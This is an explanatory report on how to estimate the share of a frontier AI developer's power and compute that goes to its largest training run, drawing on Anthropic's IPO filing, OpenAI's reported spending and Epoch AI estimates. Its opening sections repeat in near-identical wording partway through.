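# How much of a frontier AI developer's power goes to its largest training run

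## What "share of power" means for a developer's largest training run

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These companies use AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic behind such models, in data centres that can each draw as much electricity as a city. "Compute" means both the capacity of the chips and the calculations done on them. Some of the electricity goes to the developer's largest training run, the training job that uses the most power in a given period, and the rest goes to everything else the company does with its chips. No developer publishes the share that goes to its largest run, so outsiders have to estimate it, and their estimates depend heavily on what they count.

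### What a developer does with its chips

Training a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions slightly. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the pretrained model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs, a scorer grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Either stage can be a developer's largest training run.

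A developer does plenty of other work alongside its largest training run. It has several final training runs a year, meaning runs that directly produce a released model, and most are much smaller than the largest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, found that the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025 included GPT-4o mini, the video generator Sora Turbo and several GPT-4o updates, as well as the much bigger GPT-4.5. Developers also run experiments, including trial runs that engineers call "derisking runs". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast remark that appears in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to know its algorithm is right before it commits a great deal of compute to one long pretraining run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain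 and Wu, 2026) also lists synthetic data, which is training material that existing models write for new ones, and models that the company trains but never releases.

Finally there is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Much of it serves paying and free customers, and staff also use the models to write code and help with research.

The common phrase "training versus inference" obscures most of this because it confuses the type of computation with its purpose. Generating synthetic data is computationally inference, but its purpose is research. Much of an RL run is also inference, because the model must generate attempts before they can be scored. An engineer's use of a coding assistant may be counted as either. In the accounts it filed for its stock-market listing, Anthropic counts internal use as research and development (R&D), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's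 IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also describes its compute in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

When about half of a developer's compute goes to R&D, as was roughly true of OpenAI in 2025, those chips are probably working on hundreds of jobs rather than one model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a lab with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4 simultaneously. A developer's computing can also be spread across sites. Large training runs need thousands of chips with very fast links between them, but inference can run on many small clusters. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that the two companies were looking for small existing sites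 to meet demand from users.

### Power, energy and what the figures cover

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount used by equipment drawing one megawatt for one hour. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). Companies usually describe data centres in gigawatts, while descriptions of training often give energy. For example, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy that went into the final version of xAI's Grok 4 with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Comparing that energy with a data centre's power also requires knowing how long the run took.

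Power figures also differ in how much of the site they cover. IT power is what the servers, networking and storage use. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.4 and 100 MW of IT power uses 140 MW in total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for PUEs from 1.1 to 1.7.

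If the largest run and the rest of the fleet have the same PUE, the run's share of power is the same whether both are measured in IT power or both in facility power. For example, if a hypothetical developer's fleet uses 1,000 MW of IT power and its largest run uses 300 MW of that, the share is 30%. At a PUE of 1.4, dividing the run's IT power by the fleet's facility power gives 21%, while dividing the run's facility power by the fleet's IT power gives 42%. It is easy to mix the two by accident because companies often don't label their figures. Epoch AI reads OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts as IT power but gives a 10% chance that they are facility power.

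Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power gives a third number, lower than the other two. According to Ostrovsky, less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips themselves. In Epoch AI's model, each H100 accounts for about 1,275 watts at the server level and about 1,450 watts when the rest of the IT equipment is included.

All of these are usually figures for capacity, meaning the power the equipment would use at full load. Actual draw is the power measured by a meter. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, reports its "nameplate compute draw", which Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, explains as the number of installed GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) multiplied by their power draw. Despite the name, this is a capacity figure, because it stays the same whether the chips are busy or idle. The run's share of actual draw can differ from its share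 of capacity because a large training run tends to keep its chips busier than scattered experiments do. If the invented run draws 90% of its 300 MW and everything else averages 60% of the remaining 700 MW, the run accounts for 270 MW out of 690 MW, or 39% of actual draw, compared with 30% of capacity.

### Two shares and the formula that links them

"Share of power" can mean the share while running or the share over the year. The share while running is the largest run's power divided by the whole fleet's power during the run, and it shows how much of its capacity the developer was willing to commit to one job. The share over the year is the run's energy divided by all the energy the fleet used that year.

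Since energy is average power multiplied by time, the link between them is short. The run's energy is its power times its length. The fleet's energy is its average power over the year times one year. Dividing one by the other gives:

share over the year = share while running × fraction of the year the run lasts × growth adjustment

where the growth adjustment is the fleet's average power during the run divided by its average power over the whole year. For a fleet of constant size the adjustment is 1.

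Suppose the hypothetical 1,000 MW fleet stays that size and runs at capacity all year, and the 300 MW training run lasts four months. The run uses 30% of the fleet's power while it is under way. Over the year, it uses 876,000 MWh (300 MW for 2,920 hours) of the fleet's 8.76 million MWh (1,000 MW for 8,760 hours), or 10%. Both percentages are correct answers to how much of the developer's power goes to its largest run, so quoting one without saying which can mislead by a factor of three.

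Real runs may last about four months. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5's run took 90 to 165 days, or 25% to 45% of a year. If a developer started a second 300 MW run the day the first one ended, and then a third, it would have 30% of its fleet on one huge run or another all year, but the largest single run would use only 10% of the year's energy.

When a developer's fleet is growing, the run's share of the year's power depends on when the run takes place. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose the invented fleet triples at a steady rate over the year and averages 1,000 MW during the run. The share while running still averages 30%, though it falls from about 36% on the first day to 25% on the last as new chips arrive for other work. If the run occupies January to April, the growth adjustment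 is about 0.66 and the share over the year is 6.6%, because a bigger fleet uses most of the year's electricity after the run has finished. If the same run occupies September to December, the adjustment is about 1.38 and the share is 13.8%.

Calculating a share from year-end capacity, which is how OpenAI disclosed its figures, can mislead. In the January case, the fleet ends the year at nearly 2,500 MW. Dividing 300 MW by that gives 12%, which is neither of the two shares.

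### Which run, and whose chips

The numerator is the power used by the developer's largest run, whether or not the public ever sees the model, but outsiders mostly learn about released models and base their estimates on those. If the invented developer shelved the model from its 300 MW run, and its largest released model took 100 MW for the same four months, an outside estimate would be a third of the true share. Denain and Wu left out models that companies sold without a public release, and thought this made little difference because such models were probably small additions to publicly released ones. That seems reasonable for models in commercial use, but it does not cover a large run that a company abandoned.

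The newest flagship model doesn't always come from the largest run, either. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. Denain and Wu count a model's pretraining and everything after it as one final run, whereas the largest run here means a single job, either pretraining or RL.

The first difficulty with the denominator is whether to count inference that partners run. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. One reason to count those chips is that for years OpenAI took a share of the revenue, just as it earns revenue from its own inference. But OpenAI cannot move them to research, so I find it hard to see them as part of a fleet that OpenAI allocates.

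## What "share of power" means for a developer's largest training run

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). These companies use AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic behind such models, in data centres that can each draw as much electricity as a city. "Compute" means both the capacity of the chips and the calculations done on them. Some of the electricity goes to the developer's largest training run, which is the single training job that uses the most power in a given period, and the rest goes to its other work on the chips. No developer publishes the share that goes to its largest run, so outsiders have to estimate it, and their estimates depend heavily on what they count.

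### What a developer does with its chips

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve the predictions slightly. In reinforcement learning (RL), the pretrained model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a scorer grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Either stage can be a developer's largest run.

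A developer also does plenty of computing work besides its largest training run. It may have several final training runs in a year, meaning runs that directly produce a released model, and most of them are much smaller than the largest. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists GPT-4.5, GPT-4o mini, the video generator Sora Turbo and a string of GPT-4o updates among the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. Developers also run experiments, including trial runs that engineers call "derisking runs". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in a podcast remark that appears in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to know its algorithm is right before it commits a great deal of compute to one long pretraining run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D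 compute spending*, also include synthetic data, which is training material that existing models write for new ones, and models that the company trains but never releases.

The last use of power is inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Customers, both paying and free, account for much of it. Staff also use the models to write code and help with research.

The phrase "training versus inference" obscures most of this because it mixes up what the chips compute with what the company uses the result for. Generating synthetic data is computationally inference, but its purpose is research. Much of an RL run is also inference, since the model has to write out its attempts before anyone can score them. An engineer's use of a coding assistant may be counted as either training or inference. Anthropic's IPO accounts count internal use as research and development (R&D), according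 to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also describes its compute there as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Many separate jobs share a developer's R&D compute, which was roughly half of OpenAI's total in 2025. A lab with the equivalent of a million of Nvidia's H100 chips could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 simultaneously, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer's computing work can also be spread across sites. Large training runs need thousands of chips with very fast links between them, but inference can run on many small clusters. Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for small existing sites to meet demand from users.

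### Power, energy and what the figures cover

A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which equipment uses electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy, the amount used by equipment drawing one megawatt for one hour. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Companies usually describe data centres in gigawatts, while descriptions of training often give energy. For example, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy that went into the final version of xAI's Grok 4 with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Comparing that energy figure with a data centre's power in gigawatts also requires knowing how long the run took.

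Power figures also differ in how much of the site they cover. IT power is what the servers, networking and storage use. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.4 and 100 MW of IT power uses 140 MW in all. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the assumed PUE ranges from 1.1 to 1.7.

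If the run and the rest of the fleet have the same PUE, the share is the same in IT power as in facility power, but an estimator who mixes the two will get it wrong. For example, if a hypothetical developer's fleet has 1,000 MW of IT power and the largest run uses 300 MW of it, the share is 30%. At a PUE of 1.4, dividing the run's IT power by the fleet's facility power gives 21%, and dividing the run's facility power by the fleet's IT power gives 42%. This mistake is easy to make because companies don't always specify which kind of power they are reporting. Epoch AI interprets OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts as IT power but gives a 10% chance that they are facility power.

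Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated power gives a third figure, lower than the other two. Ostrovsky says that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips themselves. In Epoch AI's model, each H100 accounts for about 1,275 watts at the server level and about 1,450 watts including its share of the other IT equipment.

All of these figures usually measure capacity, the power the equipment would use at full load, rather than actual draw, which is metered. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, reports its "nameplate compute draw", which Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX*, explains as the number of installed GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) multiplied by their power draw. Despite the name, this is a capacity figure, because it stays the same whether the chips are busy or idle. A run's share of capacity can differ from its share of actual draw because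 different kinds of work load the chips differently. If the invented run draws 90% of its 300 MW and everything else averages 60% of the remaining 700 MW, the run accounts for 270 MW out of 690 MW, or 39% of actual draw.

### Two shares and the formula that links them

"Share of power" can mean either the share while running or the share over the year. The share while running is the largest run's power divided by the whole fleet's power during the run. It shows what fraction of its capacity the developer was willing to use for one job. The share over the year is the run's energy divided by all the energy the fleet used that year.

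Since energy is average power multiplied by time, the link between them is short. The run's energy is its power times its length. The fleet's energy is its average power over the year times one year. Dividing one by the other gives:

share over the year = share while running × fraction of the year the run lasts × growth adjustment

where the growth adjustment is the fleet's average power during the run divided by its average power over the whole year. For a fleet of constant size the adjustment is 1.

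Suppose the hypothetical 1,000 MW fleet stays that size and works at capacity all year, and the 300 MW run lasts four months. The run uses 30% of the fleet's power while it is under way. Over the year, it uses 10% of the fleet's energy, because 300 MW for 2,920 hours is 876,000 MWh and 1,000 MW for 8,760 hours is 8.76 million MWh. Both percentages correctly describe the share of the developer's power that goes to its largest run, so quoting one without saying which can mislead readers by a factor of three.

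Real runs may last about that long. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5's training run took 90 to 165 days, or 25% to 45% of a year. A developer could also do three 300 MW runs back to back. It would then use 30% of its fleet for large runs all year, but the largest single run would still account for only 10% of the year's energy.

A run's share of the year's electricity depends on how fast the fleet grows and when the run takes place. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the hypothetical fleet also triples over the year at a steady rate, and averages 1,000 MW during the run, the share while running is still about 30%, though it falls from 36% on the first day to 25% on the last as new chips arrive for other work. If the run lasts from January to April, the growth adjustment is about 0.66 and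 the share over the year is 6.6%, because a bigger fleet uses most of the year's electricity after the run has finished. If the run lasts from September to December, the adjustment is about 1.38 and the share is 13.8%.

Calculating the share from year-end capacity, the form in which OpenAI disclosed its figures, can give the wrong answer. In the January case, the fleet ends the year at nearly 2,500 MW. Dividing 300 MW by that gives 12%, which is neither of the two shares.

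### Which run, and whose chips

The numerator is the power used by the largest run, even if the developer never releases the model, but outsiders mostly learn about released models and base their estimates on those. If the invented developer shelved the model from its 300 MW run, and its largest released model used 100 MW for the same four months, an outside estimate would be a third of the true share. Denain and Wu left out models that companies sold without a public release, and thought this made little difference because such models were probably small additions to publicly released ones. That seems reasonable for models in commercial use, but it does not cover a large run that a company abandoned.

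The newest flagship model also isn't always the largest run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. Denain and Wu's "final run" covers a model's pretraining and everything after it, whereas "largest run" refers to a single job, either pretraining or RL.

One difficulty with the denominator is whether to count inference that partners run. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on chips that OpenAI does not control. One reason to count those chips is that OpenAI long took a share of the revenue, much as it earns money from its own inference, though that arrangement ended in April 2026. However, OpenAI cannot move the chips to research, which seems more important when the question is how a developer divides what it has. Epoch AI estimates the effect at around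 25% of OpenAI's fleet, with an upper bound of 50%. Anthropic pays for the chips on which cloud companies serve its models, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total. A comparison between the two companies therefore uses slightly different denominators.

The share is also hard to define when the developer is part of a larger company. Google and Meta own very large fleets of AI chips, but they also use them to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and Google rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic. In Epoch AI's model, Google DeepMind has between a third and two-thirds of Google's operating AI chips. The division between DeepMind and the rest of Google is unclear, since some of DeepMind's research may serve the advertising business.

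With a constant fleet and a four-month run, each choice on its own changes the invented developer's shares as follows.

| Invented case | Share while running | Share over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW run in a 1,000 MW fleet | 30% | 10% |
| Estimator sees only the released 100 MW run | 10% | 3.3% |
| Partners' inference adds 250 MW to the fleet | 24% | 8% |
| Estimator counts the parent's whole 2,000 MW fleet | 15% | 5% |

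### Shares of money, calculations and electricity

Estimates of a run's share often start from spending or from calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), rather than from electricity. The results differ even for the same run on the same chips, mainly because of model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of calculations a job performs divided by the maximum its chips could perform in the same time. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and they still use electricity and cost rent while they wait.

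To estimate a run's cost from its FLOP, Denain and Wu divide the FLOP by the chip's peak speed times its MFU to get chip-hours, then multiply by an hourly price. They assume an MFU of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining. For RL, their main text gives 0.05 to 0.20 and their appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10, which suggests that people outside the companies know these values only loosely. They also expect experiments to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

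Now suppose the invented run uses 10% of the year's chip-hours. At a uniform hourly price, it accounts for 10% of the spending. If its MFU is 0.30 and everything else averages 0.10, it performs 25% of the year's calculations. If it draws 90% of its rated power and everything else draws 60%, as before, it uses 14% of the electricity.

A run's share of power can also differ from its share of computing capacity when the fleet mixes chip generations. Researchers often count chips in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Nvidia's later GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s but needs only about 1.4 times as much IT power, in Epoch AI's model, so a run on the newest chips takes a smaller share of the fleet's power than of its computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic says the short-term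 compute it buys when demand outruns its contracts typically costs more per unit. A developer that buys such capacity for its users and keeps its largest run on chips under long contracts will spend a smaller share of its money on that run than the run's share of chip-hours would suggest.

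## How developers' compute bills divide between research and serving users

Company accounts are the best evidence of how a developer divides its compute, although they record money rather than electricity. Until late 2026 outsiders had to rely mostly on leaks and press reports. On 26 October Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company must publish this document before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic will be the first stand-alone frontier developer to list, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The information in the filing is still incomplete and may change, according to the 17 November version, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

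### Anthropic's first-half bill

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blogger thezvi, put the bill for all of 2025 at $7.3 billion, less than Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 alone.

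Of the 2026 amount, $2.38 billion was cost of revenue, which is the cost of delivering a product to paying customers. For Anthropic, this is mainly the inference that answers their requests. Tom's Hardware estimated how the remainder divides between free users and research. The percentages are shares of each half-year's total.

| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
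|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of revenue (paying customers) | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The research figure is the total minus cost of revenue and the estimated cost of free access. It is a minimum because both subtracted amounts are maximums, since cost of revenue may include things other than compute and free access may have cost less than the estimate. For example, if a quarter of the 2026 cost of revenue was not for compute, research made up about 73% of the bill. If free access also cost only half the estimate, the research share was about three-quarters.

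The bill grew by $6.6 billion between the two half-years, and on these estimates about $4.7 billion of that went to research. Serving paying customers accounted for only $1.4 billion, even though revenue rose fourteenfold. One reason is that Claude cost much less to serve per dollar of revenue. Anthropic also says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and could not meet customer demand, which Tom's Hardware thinks held serving costs down. If so, Anthropic was spending about two-thirds of its compute budget on research while it lacked the capacity to serve more paying customers. The research share looks like a deliberate choice, since the company could have moved at least some of those chips to customers.

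### Where the accounts put each kind of use

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's compute costs fall under cost of revenue, R&D, and sales and marketing. Paid inference goes under cost of revenue. Compute for free users probably goes under sales and marketing, because the article counts it separately from both paying customers and research.

When Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply it with computing power, the costs fall under two accounting headings. Anthropic books the resellers' cut as sales and marketing. Epoch AI understands that Anthropic pays for the chips involved, so their cost presumably goes under cost of revenue with the rest of paid inference. Sales and marketing came to roughly $3 billion in the first half of 2026, based on margins calculated by Tom's Hardware. At most $0.64 billion of that was compute for free users, so most of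 it was not spent on chips.

Staff use of Claude, which Anthropic books as R&D, may be substantial. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase that month, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how much of the $5.93 billion comes from staff use. That use could well grow, since Anthropic warned investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

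R&D expense is also much larger than R&D compute because it includes researchers' pay. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), a finance newsletter's reading of the filing, calculates the effect of counting half of R&D as cost of revenue. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, would drop to about 55.5% for the half-year. Working backwards from that margin gives a total R&D expense of about $9.7 billion, more than the company's entire compute bill. Comparing this figure with the $2.38 billion cost of revenue would give a research share of 80%, but much of the difference between that and 66% would be salaries and other costs that use no chips.

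OnlyCFO ran the test because Anthropic's models go out of date so quickly. Versions released in the six months to September 2026 brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so the company has to keep developing new models to maintain its sales. Some of that development could reasonably be treated as a cost of serving customers. That wouldn't change how power is divided, though, because a chip that is training next quarter's model isn't answering customers' requests, however its rent is classified.

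No cost heading covers training alone. Anthropic runs its chips as one pool and assigns capacity wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The same servers could answer requests during the working day and run experiments at night. Even if the company published how it divides the pool's cost between headings, readers would learn only the research total, which would still combine pretraining, RL, failed runs, synthetic data and the engineers' coding assistants.

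### The third quarter and the contracts ahead

Anthropic's compute cost $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026, CNN Chile reports. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter, more than the previous two quarters together and 382% more than a year earlier, as The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) also records. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares this annual rate of close to $40 billion with $433 million in 2023. He finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly, about threefold a year.

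Part of the increase came from higher prices. About half of the quarter's bill, $5.0 billion, went on compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The company said these purchases were a main cause of the loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue for each dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third.

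The first-half split may not hold for that quarter. Serving may have taken a bigger share of the money, because Anthropic buys short-term compute to cover surges in customer demand. But the chips are pooled, so renting extra capacity for customers also lets the company keep more of its long-term chips on research. Either way, the $5.0 billion doesn't measure how much more serving Anthropic did.

Anthropic's compute bill will almost certainly keep growing. By 10 November the company had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about 1.8 times the annualized third-quarter bill. The company links its recent growth in revenue per compute dollar to capacity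 that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. It therefore commits to most of its capacity long before it knows how many customers it will have, and later divides that capacity between research and serving users. Weak demand would leave more chips for research, and a surge would leave fewer unless the company rented extra ones at a higher price.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

The figures for OpenAI are less certain because the company has not published accounts of this kind. Drawing on press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion (about 71%) went to R&D and the rest to inference. The reported split for 2025 was roughly even.

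OpenAI's research share fell by about twenty percentage points in a year, while Anthropic's rose from at least 52% to at least 66% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The two companies seem to have moved in opposite directions, probably in part because OpenAI serves far more people for free, which adds inference without adding much revenue. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, one set of figures comes from a securities filing and the other from press reports, and free users may not be treated the same way in both.

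OpenAI's spending probably excludes the inference that Microsoft runs for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft uses for this are equal to about 25% of OpenAI's fleet. If they cost the same per unit, including them would change an even split between research and inference to 40% research and 60% inference.

OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 don't settle how its compute spending divided between research and serving users. The journalist Ed Zitron made the accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue also went to Microsoft. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, has provided chips for both training and ChatGPT, so its total billing is little help in working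 out the split. A 2026 split comparable to Anthropic's may not be available until OpenAI's own stock-market listing, which the company has postponed to 2027.

SpaceX is already public and builds frontier models through SpaceXAI, but its AI business is harder to interpret. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported in October that the AI business drove SpaceX's first profit as a public company. That business now includes renting Nvidia chips to Anthropic, under a contract worth up to $120.5 billion that extends into 2029. Because Anthropic decides what runs on the rented chips, dividing SpaceXAI's largest run by all the chips the business owns would understate how much of its own working fleet the run takes. Adding the two companies' fleets would count the rented chips twice.

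### What a research share implies for one run

R&D compute includes all of a developer's training runs, so R&D's share of compute spending is an upper limit on training's share. R&D took at least two-thirds, and perhaps as much as three-quarters, of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and about half of OpenAI's in 2025. The largest run's share is smaller, because R&D also covers other training runs, experiments and internal use of models. The accounts do not separate final training runs from the rest of R&D.

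The ceiling applies to the whole period that the accounts cover, so it limits a run's share over the year more directly than its share while running. Suppose a developer with a constant fleet spends 66% of its compute on R&D over six months. A run that took 80% of the fleet for two of those months would use 27% of the half-year's compute, leaving 39% for experiments before and after it, so the accounts alone could not rule it out. Such a run is still implausible because the developer must serve customers every day. If serving them takes about a third of the fleet throughout, no run can use more than the other two-thirds at any one time.

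The accounts set no lower limit on the largest run's share of compute. It could have been 5% or 50% of Anthropic's compute under the filing's figures, as long as other research made up the difference. The filing does show that around a quarter to a third of the compute bill went to serving customers. That part of the fleet draws power whatever the company trains, so even a developer that ran no experiments would need considerably more power than its largest run uses.

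### From spending shares to power shares

Anthropic's third quarter shows how much a share of spending can differ from a share of power. The company doesn't say how much more its short-term compute cost, but if it cost twice as much per megawatt, the $5.0 billion spent on it would have bought as much power as $2.5 billion under long contracts, while the other $4.9 billion bought its usual amount. If all the short-term capacity served customers and everything else did research, research took 49% of the money but 66% of the power. If the uses were reversed, research took 51% of the money but 34% of the power. Neither extreme is realistic because the chips are pooled, but research's share of power could vary about twofold while its share of spending barely changed.

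Hardware adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs (its own AI chips), and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but does not publish a percentage or gigawatt figure for any of them. Its lease with Broadcom, worth about $161 billion, is for TPU equipment, whereas a cloud contract normally also covers the building and electricity. If pretraining ran mostly on one type of chip and inference mostly on another, their shares of the bill would not reliably indicate their shares of the power.

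Developers also pay for idle chips. Reuters reported in September, according to IBTimes UK, that Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and that about 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available, so an idle server costs it as much as a busy one while drawing much less electricity. A long training run keeps its chips busy, so it probably takes a larger share of the metered electricity than of the bill. The effect is less clear for inference because customer demand varies over the day, and chips waiting for requests draw less power unless the company uses them for research in the quiet hours.

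## How much research spending goes to final training runs

Anthropic's accounts give a total for research compute but no figure for any single run. To find the share of such a total that went into released models, an outsider has to estimate the cost of each model's final training run and divide the sum by the total. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's 2024 spending, and in March 2026 Denain and Wu did the same for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs came to 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

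### OpenAI's research bill in 2024

The total for OpenAI comes from reports in The Information and The New York Times, which drew on documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024. The reports put 2024 spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. OpenAI was amortising the research compute, spreading its cost over "multiple years", so Epoch AI treated the $1 billion as one year's share of a larger sum. It assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of R&D compute, and inference brings the total to $6.8 billion. Epoch AI combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them.

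These numbers are fairly uncertain because the last quarter of 2024 was still a projection when OpenAI showed investors the documents. Epoch AI checked them against other information about OpenAI's finances. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly lost a great deal of money, which fits a compute bill of around $6 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would also leave a plausible margin of about 50% on serving customers.

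For the numerator, Epoch AI counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The window starts three months into 2024 because a company trains a model some months before the public sees it.

GPT-4.5 makes up most of the total. Epoch AI usually estimates how much computation went into a model and converts that to a cost, but for GPT-4.5 it had better evidence about the cluster, including satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. It therefore multiplied the number of chips by the hours and the price per chip-hour. The low and high inputs below are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle column and the bottom row are calculated from them.

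| GPT-4.5's final run | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size (H100s) | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Length (days) | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |
| Cost | $130 million | $1.19 billion | $390 million |

The middle values are geometric means (the square root of low times high), which suit quantities that are as likely to be half the estimate as double it. They give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of roughly $400 million. The low and high totals in the bottom row exaggerate the uncertainty, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high. If the inputs vary independently and follow the skewed (log-normal) distribution that Denain and Wu use in their study, there is about an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million.

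The other models were much cheaper to train. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4o mini a tenth to a fifth of that, and Sora Turbo 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. For the o-series, OpenAI's first reasoning models, it assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the models they started from. With the prices and chip utilisation that Denain and Wu use, the middles of these ranges come to about $60 million for GPT-4o, $26 million for Sora Turbo and less than $20 million for everything else.

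That makes about $100 million, close to the roughly $90 million left after subtracting GPT-4.5's cost from Epoch AI's total. The total is 9.6% of $5 billion, or $480 million. That is about 7% of the $6.8 billion OpenAI spent on all its compute and 16% of the $3 billion it labelled training. Most of that $3 billion went to something other than the final runs of released models, such as scaling experiments.

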